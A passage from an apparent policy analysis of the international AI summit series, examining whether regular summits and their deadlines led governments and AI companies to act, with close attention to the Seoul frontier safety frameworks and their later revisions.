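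Two groups make this complaint, and they disagree about what the summits should have been doing. People who worry about frontier AI think the summits began well and then dropped the subject. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, gives the fullest account in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), published by RUSI, a British defence think tank. He writes that discussions of risk in Paris "were not so much deprioritised as excised". Experts presented their work on security threats and company safety plans in nearby hotels because the official programme had no place for it, and the organisers put discussion of the new International AI Safety Report in a back room. In *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit*, from the Indian news site BOOM, a participant in New Delhi similarly recalled that people discussed risks such as loss of control "in the corridors with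 greater urgency than ever".

The other group thinks the summits never dealt with the public's concerns. A month before New Delhi, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, published an essay objecting even to the achievements that safety researchers admire. It argued that the Bletchley Park declaration and the Seoul pledges covered a narrow band of future risks and contained much less on jobs, competition and children's safety. It also warned that voluntary pledges can create an "illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. Alanoca and Okolo likewise write that sessions on solidarity and societal impact were "never truly centered". They report that civil society groups were missing from the main discussions in New Delhi on the day the technology executives appeared. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reports that Amnesty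 International complained about the lack of concrete commitments on predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare.

Only the safety researchers describe meetings that turned into ritual, since AI Now sees no better period from which they declined. The decline the researchers describe came by the third meeting, in Paris, so repetition is unlikely to have caused it. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself blames a rapid change in governments' political priorities. The summits' names also went from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact," while Britain and the United States renamed or replaced their safety institutes. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how to verify claims about AI safety, these changes had separate causes, even though they all pointed away from catastrophic risk.

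The two groups would also want different changes. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it would be a mistake to try to bring safety back into New Delhi's crowded agenda, and preferred small, specialised channels for it. Alanoca and Okolo want more kinds of people involved and more of the talks held in the open, so a host who satisfied one group would probably annoy the other.

The critics' writing is good evidence about agendas, rooms and guest lists, but weaker evidence about results. AI Now's essay and Gupta (2026), *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, appeared before the New Delhi summit. Sinha's article came out halfway through, before anyone had seen the declaration. The critics also rely on each other's work. Sinha draws on an analysis of the programme by the Internet Freedom Foundation, which Apar Gupta founded, and Alanoca and Okolo cite Sinha's account of it.

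Sinha writes that the hope in 2023 was for the AI summits to grow into something like the UN climate conferences, with progress on commitments at every meeting. Other critics, however, hold up those conferences as the model of an empty ritual. Sinha's complaint is that the AI summits lack continuity, which a more regular process might fix.

### In defence of ceremony

Meyer and Rowan are less hostile to ceremony than people who borrow their theory tend to be. They take no position on whether decoupled organisations are effective overall. They argue that people who publicly display confidence in an organisation also commit themselves to making things work "backstage", and that this good faith "is in no way fraudulent". For example, a minister who has publicly praised AI safety cooperation may find it harder to cut the budget of the institute that does the testing.

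Gray similarly concedes that some of her zombies may be useful, because officials exchange information at their meetings and gradually come to see problems in the same way. The 2026 brief contains her best example of a quiet forum that later proved useful, the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation. It had managed American aid under the Marshall Plan and lost its purpose when the money ran out in the 1950s. Its members tried and failed to negotiate a free trade area, and to an observer in 1958 their regular meetings would have seemed to achieve little. But they kept meeting and used the forum to redesign the organisation, which became the OECD in 1961.

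Weak texts may also simply reflect disagreement between governments. The United States refused to sign in Paris but endorsed the vaguer New Delhi declaration. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* suggests that the endorsement may show some American openness to voluntary cooperation, despite the administration's rejection of binding international rules. It adds that the shift in focus from safety to spreading AI more widely reflects what much of the world wants. If so, the text became weaker on safety because more countries had a say in it. Depledge's more recent view of the climate talks is similar. She told Carbon Brief that many of the talks' apparent inefficiencies are inherent in a process where all nations are equal and all want a say, although she still wants major reforms, including to voting.

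These replies are reasonable, but defenders can use them to excuse almost anything. They can say that a dormant forum might become the next OECD, or that an empty paragraph might conceal an honest dispute. One way to check is to see where the text is vague. If disagreement explains the vagueness, governments should be specific where they agree, and their officials should be able to name the points in dispute, as the AI safety institutes did when they published their list of open questions. If a declaration is vague throughout, decay seems the more likely explanation.

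### What would count against the ritual view

The theory that regular meetings turn into ritual should be falsifiable. Meyer and Rowan predict that ceremonial organisations avoid evaluation, so a forum whose members regularly published who had kept the previous year's promises and who had not would be strong evidence against it. Switzerland could provide this evidence in June 2027 by opening the Geneva summit with a report on whether each company has kept its Seoul pledges and New Delhi commitments. If the organisers present new promises without reviewing the old ones, the sceptics will have a stronger case.

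If a government changed its position because of something it learned, that would be evidence against ossification. For example, a state might oppose shared testing standards at one meeting, then accept them at the next, with its officials citing findings in the International AI Safety Report. That would be hard to explain if negotiators had stopped processing new information. A change that followed an election would be much weaker evidence.

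Judging whether an organisation is a zombie takes longer, because a run of meetings without results can be either stagnation or preparation for a change. Gray therefore advises comparing an organisation with its own past over several periods. For a summit held roughly once a year, that means waiting for several more meetings. Nobody can yet rule out the ritual view from one productive summit or confirm it from New Delhi alone.

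The harsher claim, that summits replace action, needs separate evidence, because a summit can be useless without doing any damage. A clear example would be a minister who shelved an AI bill and cited the summit's voluntary pledges as the reason. AI Now warns of this kind of effect but gives no example.

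## The case that design and politics matter more than frequency

Some people think the schedule of meetings has only a minor effect on what happens, while supporters and critics of regular meetings both consider it important. Some policy researchers expect a summit's results to depend mostly on who prepares it, who attends and who checks afterwards whether participants kept their promises. Realist scholars of international relations think that powerful states do what suits them and that meetings only record it.

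### What surrounds a summit

The Oxford memo of February 2025 sets out a detailed design for the AI summits, in which frequency is only one of five choices. The others are hosting, participation, the agenda and the secretariat, which is the office that handles administration. Velasco and colleagues give regular meetings some of the credit for the summits' early successes, but they recommend holding summits less often than every six months, the pace in 2024. They argue that rushed summits risk becoming repetitive and that poorer countries struggle to attend frequent ones.

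| Schedule | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| One summit a year, with online meetings and working groups in between | Predictable, and easier to organise | May react too slowly, and relies on people staying active between summits |
| A summit about every six months, with movable dates | Leaders meet more often and can respond to events | Shifting dates cause uncertainty, and the burden on organisers stays high |
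| One summit a year, plus an interim meeting of a core group | Leaders make decisions yearly, and experts get time for detail | Creates two classes of participant and needs more planning |

They prefer the last option. At the interim meeting, ministers and experts would discuss new science, check progress on earlier commitments and prepare for the next summit. Some governments would still meet about every six months, but leaders would attend only every other meeting.

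Each summit host does most of the administrative work and then hands over to the next. This is cheap and flexible, but records and contacts can get lost. A permanent, independent secretariat would preserve them and could track commitments, but it would cost money, require long negotiations and leave hosts with less freedom. Its location could also cause distrust. China, for example, does not belong to the OECD, which might otherwise be an obvious home. Velasco and colleagues recommend a compromise in which a small core team stays on from one summit to the next and works alongside the host's staff.

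The hosting plan from Velasco and colleagues also mixes several approaches. A fixed rotation would be predictable, but the turn might fall to a country that wasn't ready. A vote among bidders would produce committed hosts but favour rich countries. Two countries can share the job, as Britain and South Korea did, but they might deadlock. Their plan would move the summit from region to region, let core countries in each region bid, and choose the winner two years ahead. Successive hosts would then work together as a troika.

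A host that chooses its own topics has a strong reason to make the summit succeed, but the topics may change every time. The memo's remedy is modelled on the Council of the European Union, where three successive presidencies agree on an 18-month programme. Those presidencies last six months each, whereas three annual AI summits would span two years, so the hosts would be planning for AI systems that nobody had built yet. Velasco and colleagues propose that a committee of core countries regularly update the plan with expert advice.

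Most of this case rests on analogy. Velasco and colleagues name bodies that use the various arrangements, such as the G7 and the OECD, but don't measure which get better results. The AI summits provide a rough test. Bletchley Park and Seoul had the same format and the same 28 invited participants, and the company pledges made at Seoul built on the Bletchley declaration. For the Paris summit, France widened the guest list and added topics such as culture and the future of work, and safety was no longer the main focus. The gap between summits had grown only from about seven months to nine, which seems too little to explain the difference. But a new American administration had taken office three weeks before Paris, so the design and the politics changed at the same time.

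### A small group for advanced AI and a large one for public benefits

The memo's central proposal is to split each summit into two tracks. A core group of governments would run the track on advanced AI, and the leading AI companies would take part, perhaps as observers. (Two of the memo's 30 authors worked at Google DeepMind, which would presumably be one of those companies.) The other track would cover public benefits, such as using AI to speed up scientific research. It would have many more participants, and the host would set its agenda. Political declarations would come mainly from the advanced AI track.

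Velasco and colleagues suggest choosing the core group by criteria such as AI capability, concentration of experts and legal authority over leading developers. Their provisional list has 16 members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

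A group of 16 should find it easier to agree. If each member has a 5% chance of refusing a sentence, as in the earlier example, all 16 would accept it 44% of the time, compared with about 1% in New Delhi. But the group includes the United States and Britain, which both refused to sign in Paris, and making a group smaller doesn't help if the members who object are still in it.

The list also shows how a core group could lose legitimacy. It leaves out 13 of the 28 participants that Britain invited to Bletchley Park, including Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, and it has no members from Africa or Latin America. Since only core members could host, a regional rotation would have no eligible host when it reached Africa. Switzerland is missing too, so the memo's rules would have excluded the host of the 2027 summit, even though Velasco and colleagues want neutral venues. They do say governments should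 review the criteria from time to time.

Countries without a say in one forum can turn to another. The UN Dialogue drew more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Before the New Delhi summit, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, described plans for a separate network on AI safety testing for the Global South (loosely, the world's poorer countries). The network was planned because the existing network of AI safety institutes focuses mainly on richer countries.

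There is still a good argument for a separate track. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the UN Dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. If every government has an equal say over the agenda, safety may never reach the top. But the same result suggests that many governments would see an exclusive safety track as serving other people's priorities.

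How much this matters probably depends on the agreement. A few governments could agree on how to test frontier AI before release, because only a few countries have companies that build it. They would have much less standing to decide how the rest of the world should use it.

### What governments took up

In July 2026, Velasco and colleagues published an update, *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later*. They welcomed the growth in participation and the naming of hosts through 2028, but found that the series still relied on informal governance, an ad hoc secretariat and agendas driven by the host. They argued that these arrangements limited the series' long-term effect on policy.

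| Recommendation in February 2025 | Position by summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| Choose hosts two years ahead, from competing bids | Hosts known through 2028, but still volunteers |
| Hold a summit every year | Gaps of 12 months and then 16 |
| Add interim technical meetings | Still a proposal |
| Keep a core team between summits | Secretariat still ad hoc |
| Let three successive hosts plan the agenda | Each host still sets its own |
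| Separate advanced AI from public benefits | Still a proposal |
| Work regularly with the UN and the safety institutes | Some contact, but no fixed arrangement |

Governments mostly took up the advice that required them to give up the least. Announcing a future host takes nothing away from the current one, whereas a joint agenda or a permanent office would. Ten of the update's 14 authors had also worked on the original memo, so it isn't surprising that they still favour its main ideas. They may well be right that informality has held the summits back, but nobody has tried running the series any other way.

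Switzerland could still change some of this. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026), an account of an online workshop that May, Swiss officials said they were considering how to make the series more institutional without duplicating the UN Dialogue. The about 65 participants wanted a public register of commitments, with a named owner and a timeline for each, and reviews between summits. They also asked for travel funding, help with visas and a formal role for civil society in setting the agenda.

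By August, the Swiss Federal Office of Communications had announced a theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and two priorities: the opportunities of AI, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The priorities are close to the memo's two subjects. But the preparatory events are open to companies, researchers and civil society, so they are not the small technical meetings that Velasco and colleagues had in mind.

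In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, the nonprofit Partnership on AI promises to track past and future summit commitments, which is part of what a secretariat would do. It can publish what it finds, but it can't make governments answer its questions.

### The realist view

Velasco and colleagues write that keeping governments committed will matter more than any particular design. Realists go much further. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, starts from five assumptions:

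- no authority stands above states
- every state has some ability to attack others
- no state can be certain what the others intend
- states want above all to survive
- they think strategically about how to do so, though they sometimes miscalculate

If these assumptions are true, each state has to watch its power relative to its rivals. States still cooperate often, but only as far as this rivalry allows. Mearsheimer defines institutions as rules for how states should cooperate and compete. He argues that these rules reflect the self-interested calculations of the great powers and have "no independent effect on state behavior", or at most a marginal one.

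A realist would therefore expect AI summits to record whatever the strongest states already wanted, whether they took place every six months or every five years. Sceptics who see summits as rituals also expect little from them, but many think better procedures would help. A realist would expect a better secretariat to improve the records of meetings but do little to change what states agree to.

A small change to the earlier prisoner's dilemma shows how rivalry can outweigh frequency. Suppose each government subtracts a share $w$ of its rival's points from its own. Cooperation then requires

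$\delta \ge (2+3w)/(4+w)$.

With $w = 0$, the threshold is still 0.5. With $w = 0.5$, it rises to 0.78, and the longest workable gap between meetings falls from 2.3 years to about 10 months. With $w = 1$, one side's gain is the other's loss and no schedule works. The differences between actual summit intervals matter only if $w$ is between about 0.3 and 0.6, when the seven-month gap before Seoul is short enough to sustain cooperation and the sixteen-month gap before Geneva is too long. As before, the numbers are only illustrative.

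AI fits the realist account in several ways. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Both countries are building their own groups. The American-led Pax Silica, which covers supply chains for chips and AI, had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. The next month in Shanghai, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

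Tanner and colleagues also summarise a discussion among policy experts on 23 July 2026. The participants doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much that September unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues. Their examples were incidents involving open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, and the reporting of AI risks to the financial system. They agreed that American involvement would improve any forum's chances. These were anonymous forecasts, so they are weak evidence about what meetings can achieve, but they show that close observers of the talks see the great powers as the main constraint.

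### Where the realist account has trouble

Keohane and Martin (1995), replying to Mearsheimer, asked why major states would spend resources on expanding institutions that didn't matter. By their account, his answer was that American policymakers disliked realism and so preferred the institutionalists' ideas. That answer fits poorly with a theory in which states pursue their interests strategically. Ruggie (1995) added that American officials had institutional aims of their own after the Second World War, in their policy towards the UN, NATO and European unification, and that realists consistently opposed those aims. Realists could explain Pax Silica and its Chinese counterpart more easily, as tools for gathering allies, but states would have no reason to build such tools if they had no effect.

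Realism also has difficulty explaining why meetings held under similar politics produced different results. The United States and China had the same leaders during the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, and the balance of power hardly changed from one summit to the next. Yet only Seoul produced company pledges with a deadline, and a Chinese firm also signed. A realist can reply that the great powers gave up nothing in either case, since the pledges were voluntary and came from companies.

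The same American administration rejected the Paris statement and endorsed the New Delhi one a year later. In the Paris text, carried by the newswire CNW (2025), the signatories praised the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and reaffirmed their commitment to start a UN dialogue and scientific panel. India got the American endorsement by finding wording that France had not, so the host had some influence over the text, even if, as a realist would say, Washington gave up nothing by endorsing the vaguer New Delhi statement. This does not show whether the host influenced what governments did next.

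Timing is a bigger problem for the strict version of the theory. The United States was about as powerful in February 2025 as it had been at the Seoul summit nine months earlier, yet its policy on AI safety talks had changed because it had a new president. Mearsheimer explains states' behavior by their position relative to other states, which leaves little room for elections to matter. This objection does little to weaken the looser claim that politics matters more than scheduling.

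Mearsheimer was also writing about whether institutions prevent wars, so his argument should apply best where governments believe AI will decide who is militarily strongest, and less well to shared problems such as criminals misusing AI.

Good design might also change what governments want. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes letting countries import the most advanced AI chips only if they accept international safeguards on frontier AI. Summits every six to twelve months would help develop the rules, but governments would follow the rules to get the chips. The plan relies on a concentrated supply chain, in which many steps have only one to three companies. Realists could accept much of this, because the countries that control the chips would have the power. It would be harder to use the threat of withholding chips against those countries.

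Hosts can also sometimes work around the great powers. C2ES's *COP30 Mitigation Ambition Reflections* (2026) lists the American withdrawal among the reasons consensus at the climate conferences has become harder, and notes that presidencies have responded with initiatives outside the formal negotiations. A host can launch these without American consent, but they do not bind the United States.

### Six questions on which the views differ

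- Do deadlines produce action? Supporters of regular meetings think so, while sceptics expect participants to announce what they had already planned.
- Does repetition raise ambition? If it does, each round of promises should go further than the last. Negotiators might instead become more fixed in their positions, and a realist would expect ambition to rise and fall with national interests.
- Can a forum survive failure? The insurance argument works only if it can, and if its members are still willing to use it afterwards.
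- How much does the host decide? Velasco and colleagues want to share out the host's powers because they think those powers are large. If realists are right, changing the host should make little difference while the great powers want the same things.
- What do interruptions do? If regular meetings keep cooperation going, cancelling or postponing one should cause some damage. If the meetings are rituals, work should carry on much as before, and a gap might even give governments time to do something useful.
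- Can a calendar match the pace of AI? Supporters of frequent meetings hope that shorter gaps will keep agreements up to date, while Velasco and colleagues would leave more of that work to technical meetings between summits. Neither will be enough if governments take longer to agree on rules than companies take to make them obsolete.

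## Did summit deadlines make companies and governments act?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of pledges that AI companies made in Seoul, are the best available test of whether a summit deadline gets results. The British and South Korean governments announced the pledges on 21 May 2024. The deadline was the Paris summit, which opened 265 days later.

### What the companies promised

Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would keep its most advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents, lists eight commitments. Four of them cover the main content of the framework:

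- how the company assesses risks, including before it releases a system
- the thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable"
- how it will keep risks below those thresholds
- what it will do if a system crosses one, which in the extreme means not developing or releasing the system at all

Under the other four, companies promised to keep improving their methods, give staff the responsibility and resources to carry them out, report publicly on their progress, and explain what part outsiders play. They could change their approach later but had to tell the public and give their reasons.

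The companies promised to publish a document and to act on it. The second promise requires little of them until a system crosses a threshold, so it is hard to know whether a company would abandon a profitable system that did.

### Six frameworks in nine days

Twelve companies have published a framework. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected and dated every public version. The last column of the table uses *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a March 2025 review by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR looked for nine elements, such as risk thresholds, security for the model and conditions for halting development.

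| Company | First framework | Timing relative to the opening of the Paris summit | METR elements present (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | 510 days before | 9 |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 420 days before | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 269 days before | 9 |
| Naver | 17 June 2024 | 238 days before | 5 |
| Magic | 2 July 2024 | 223 days before | 7 |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 7 days before | 8 |
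| G42 | 6 February 2025 | 4 days before | 9 |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | 2 days before | 9 |
| Amazon | 9 February 2025 | 1 day before | 8 |
| xAI (draft) | 10 February 2025 | Same day | 5 |
| Cohere | 11 February 2025 | 1 day after | 3 |
| Nvidia | 17 February 2025 | 7 days after | 3 |

Magic and Nvidia were not among the original sixteen signatories. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported on 7 February that they had joined, along with the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. Magic had published its framework seven months before it signed.

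Three of the sixteen original signatories already had a framework when the Seoul summit opened. Seven more published one by the end of the Paris summit, six of them in the nine days from 3 to 11 February. Before that, no original signatory had published a first framework for more than seven months. If the seven companies had published at random times between the two summits, the chance that at least one would have published in those nine days was about 21%.

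Companies that already had frameworks also published updates that week. Google DeepMind released a new version of its framework on 4 February, and OpenAI (2025) published a progress report on its voluntary commitments on 7 February. The name of Amazon's file ends in "2-7-final-2-9", which suggests someone was still editing it the day before the summit. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and released the final version in August.

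Nvidia was the twelfth company to publish a framework, and Zhu's collection, which runs to the summer of 2026, shows no other company doing so after it. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 did not prompt any of the signatories without a framework to publish one.

The documents finished in a hurry were not clearly less complete. The six from early February contain an average of seven of METR's nine elements, ranging from all nine at G42 and Microsoft to three at Cohere, whose framework deals mainly with risks to its business customers. Naver published almost eight months before the deadline and included only five. The later companies could borrow from published examples, which may have made up for the rush. METR counts only whether an element is present, which reveals little about its quality.

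### How many companies kept the promise

ITU cites a tracker count from the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, in which six companies met the pledges in full, four met them in part and six fell short. Ten of the sixteen had therefore not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. The watchdog also gave the signatories letter grades. Anthropic received the highest, a B-, and six companies received an F. All the companies had vague risk thresholds, according to the watchdog, so "fully met" overstates what the best six did.

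Ten of the original signatories had published a framework by the end of the Paris summit, but some of those, including Meta and xAI, had left out part of what they promised. This probably explains the six full and four partial results. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of published frameworks, four of the other six signatories (Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) had published nothing that qualified. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

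Mistral's absence is awkward because it is a French company that missed a deadline set by a summit in Paris. Inflection never published a framework either, although when the pledges were announced, the UK government quoted its co-founder Reid Hoffman looking forward to "discussing our safety framework alongside other companies" in France. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, from November 2025, reports that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one. But *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) notes that 17 Chinese developers had recently made similar promises under a separate Chinese initiative.

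By July 2026, Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). (The institute had listed Z.ai's framework as published in a November 2025 table, but METR's list and the institute's own later review both contradict that.)

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reached a harsher assessment in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. These scores show how much a company could leave out and still meet the deadline. They don't measure compliance, because the Seoul signatories never promised to match the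 nuclear industry.

### Would the companies have published anyway?

Some companies would certainly have published safety frameworks without the Seoul deadline, since three frameworks existed before it was set. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework six weeks before the Bletchley Park summit.

Earlier summits may still deserve a little credit for companies' safety frameworks. In a post for the Paris summit, OpenAI wrote that it had published its framework "following the Bletchley summit", though "following" may only mean "after". Companies can also prepare for a summit without a formal deadline, and Google DeepMind published its first framework four days before the Seoul summit opened.

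The six frameworks from February 2025 are harder to judge, because a company might have finished its document in November and held it back for the publicity. But Britain's AI Security Institute organised a "Road to France" conference for researchers and experts from the signatory companies because it thought there was still enough work to do. xAI's unfinished draft also looks more like rushed work than a document held back for publicity.

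Regulation is another possible cause. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* points out that the European Union's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI already called for companies to adopt a framework and make it available to the EU's AI Office, so a company that expected to sign the code had a reason to write one whatever happened in Paris. But the draft doesn't explain why so many companies published in the same nine days, or why they made their frameworks public when the draft called only for sharing them with the AI Office.

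California's law on frontier AI can't explain the cluster either, because it took effect on 1 January 2026. But two companies released frameworks shortly before that date. Anthropic released a separate compliance framework on 19 December 2025, and xAI released a new framework on 30 December. Other companies had done much the same before the Paris summit, but this deadline was set by law. The law also carries fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework.

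This suggests that deadlines prompt action much more than the meetings themselves do. Supporters of summits can fairly reply that somebody has to set the deadline. In May 2024 California had no law that did so, and two governments got sixteen companies from several continents to accept a deadline without passing legislation. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the pledges at the time but told Computer Weekly that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

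The pledges were also fairly easy to accept because they committed companies to writing down a practice that three of the leading developers had already adopted. Companies might respond much worse to a deadline for something expensive, such as delaying a release until outside testers had approved it.

The promises that companies made to the White House in 2023 offer one way to see what they do without a summit deadline. The White House had created no way to monitor these promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using only what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system. The average there was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

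So companies fulfilled, or at least documented, about half of a set of promises made without a summit. That result isn't directly comparable with the results from Seoul. Many of the White House indicators describe things that a large AI company would do anyway, such as supporting safety research or reporting what its models can do. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a promise, companies publish a report on whether it changed their behaviour. The Seoul pledges include reporting on what companies do, but not on what they would have done otherwise.

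Comparing companies that signed the Seoul pledges with those that didn't gives weaker evidence. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, neither of which had signed. But a company that already wants to publish a framework is more likely to pledge to do it, so some of the difference would exist without the summit.

Thirteen of the original signatories had no framework when they signed, and the pledge caused at most seven of them to publish one. The deadline very probably determined when six of those seven published, and it probably led at least a few to finish a framework they would otherwise have postponed or never written. It had no visible effect on the remaining six of the thirteen, except perhaps at IBM and Samsung.

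### What happened to the frameworks afterwards

In the most demanding part of the Seoul pledge, companies promised not to develop or release a system whose risks they couldn't control. According to the Future of Life Institute, by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if a system approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

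Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which received the lowest score, told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own safety controls. Those are reasons to be careful with the grades, which depend more on judgement than a finding that a company has removed a promise from a document does.

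Zhu tested this more systematically by following individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. He found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. For example, one Google DeepMind threshold concerned AI that speeds up AI research. An earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of what would count. The later version mentions only a substantial acceleration "from historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

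The 75% figure leaves out the 173 new commitments Zhu found, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. When these are included, weakened or removed commitments make up about 48% of all changes. The coding is also limited because an AI model made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the sample, did the first round with Zhu's guidance, and no second person coded the documents independently.

The Seoul pledge allowed companies to change their approach if they explained the changes in public. Zhu also compared each revision with the company's own account of it. Where companies published an account, they did not identify 30% of the important changes even in general terms. For 64%, they did not tell the reader both what changed and in which direction. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Its framework once required a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK. In June 2026 the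 company replaced this limit with a general statement about acceptable risk, and gave no reason.

The deadline seems to have worked only once. It got companies to publish documents, but neither the Paris nor the New Delhi summit set a date for them to show that they were still keeping the promises in those documents. The pressure to update now comes largely from regulators. California requires a developer that makes an important change to its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and Europe's code calls for a review at least once a year.

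### What each summit produced

The companies' frameworks are only one of the things that the summits were supposed to deliver.

| Summit | Output | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | A British AI safety institute | Still running, under a new name |
| Bletchley Park | An international scientific report | First version ready for Seoul, with later editions since |
| Seoul | Safety frameworks from 16 companies, due by Paris | Ten published by the end of the Paris summit |
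| Seoul | An agreement among governments to work on thresholds for severe risks | No agreed thresholds in the Paris statement |
| Paris | Renewed support for a UN dialogue and scientific panel | Both now exist, but UN members had agreed to create them in 2024 |
| New Delhi | Company commitments on AI usage data and testing in more languages | Industry guidance on multilingual testing |

Bletchley Park's outputs, an AI safety institute in Britain and an international scientific report, have lasted longest. The summit gave the British government a good occasion to announce the institute, but the institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers had set up earlier in 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes both the institute and the summit as responses to the concerns that followed the release of ChatGPT. If that is right, the two share a cause. The scientific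 report is a clearer success for the summit, because governments commissioned it there.

The Seoul summit allows an unusually direct comparison between companies and governments, because both made commitments there with the same next summit, in France, ahead of them. Alongside the company pledges, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work together to identify the thresholds at which an AI system's abilities could pose severe risks, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the thresholds would be decided in France. Most of the companies produced a document, but the governments produced no shared thresholds.

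Several things may explain the difference. Each company could write its framework alone, whereas the governments had to agree with one another. A public list would name any company that published nothing, but nobody could say which of 27 governments had failed to identify a threshold. By then, France had also moved the agenda away from safety, and the American administration had changed. An approaching summit is probably most useful when one organisation can do the work alone and outsiders can see whether it has.

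Governments did act on another Seoul agreement, to connect their AI safety institutes, and the network first met six months later. Its members were specialised public bodies with existing staff and a shared technical interest, so they had less to negotiate than the leaders did.

### The New Delhi commitments

The companies that endorsed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments in February 2026 agreed to help governments understand how people use AI and to strengthen testing in different languages and cultures. Both aims are worthwhile, but it is much harder to tell whether a company has met them than whether a Seoul signatory had a safety framework by the deadline. A company could add one language to its tests and say it had strengthened them.

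The industry has done some work since. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*. The brief deals with tests of whether AI systems could help people carry out serious cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most current safety tests cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, so a system may refuse a dangerous request in English and answer the same one in a language its developers never checked. The brief cites the New Delhi commitments as a sign that governments and companies recognise this gap.

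Guidance is an early step, and it doesn't show that any company now tests its systems in more languages. New reports under the commitment on usage data would be weak evidence that the summit changed anything, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both already published research in 2025 on how people use their chatbots.

The Geneva summit in June 2027 is the obvious time to check the New Delhi commitments, and the Partnership on AI has promised to track summit commitments. To assess them as the Midas Project assessed Seoul's, its staff would first have to decide what counts as success, such as a minimum number of languages or a yearly release of usage data. They would also need to know what each company was doing in February 2026, or they could credit the summit with work that was already finished.

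### How the G7 and G20 score promises

Researchers have checked G7 and G20 summit promises for much longer. The best-known scores come from groups at the University of Toronto led by the political scientist John Kirton. After a summit, they choose some commitments and score each member on each one, giving +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure. An average score of $\bar{s}$ is converted to a percentage with the formula $50(1+\bar{s})$, so an average of 0.5 becomes 75%.

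On this scale, the Seoul companies would score 50%, because the six that met the pledges cancel out the six that fell short. The score would be the same if all sixteen companies had done half of what they pledged. The result also depends on which commitments the researchers choose. And a high score doesn't show that the summit had any effect, because a government gets full marks even for carrying out a policy it had planned before the summit.

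Kirton, Roudev and Sunderland think that ministers can help leaders keep their promises. In *Making G8 Leaders Deliver* (2007), they examined G8 health commitments from 1996 to 2006 and recommended that leaders set a one-year deadline for each commitment and create a standing institution for health ministers. Supporters of regular AI summits want similar measures.

Higher scores on subjects that have their own ministerial meetings would fit this advice but wouldn't prove that the meetings help, since ministers tend to meet regularly on subjects that governments already take seriously, such as finance. A better test would be to follow one subject from before its ministers began to meet until several years afterwards, while checking that the promises hadn't become easier to keep.

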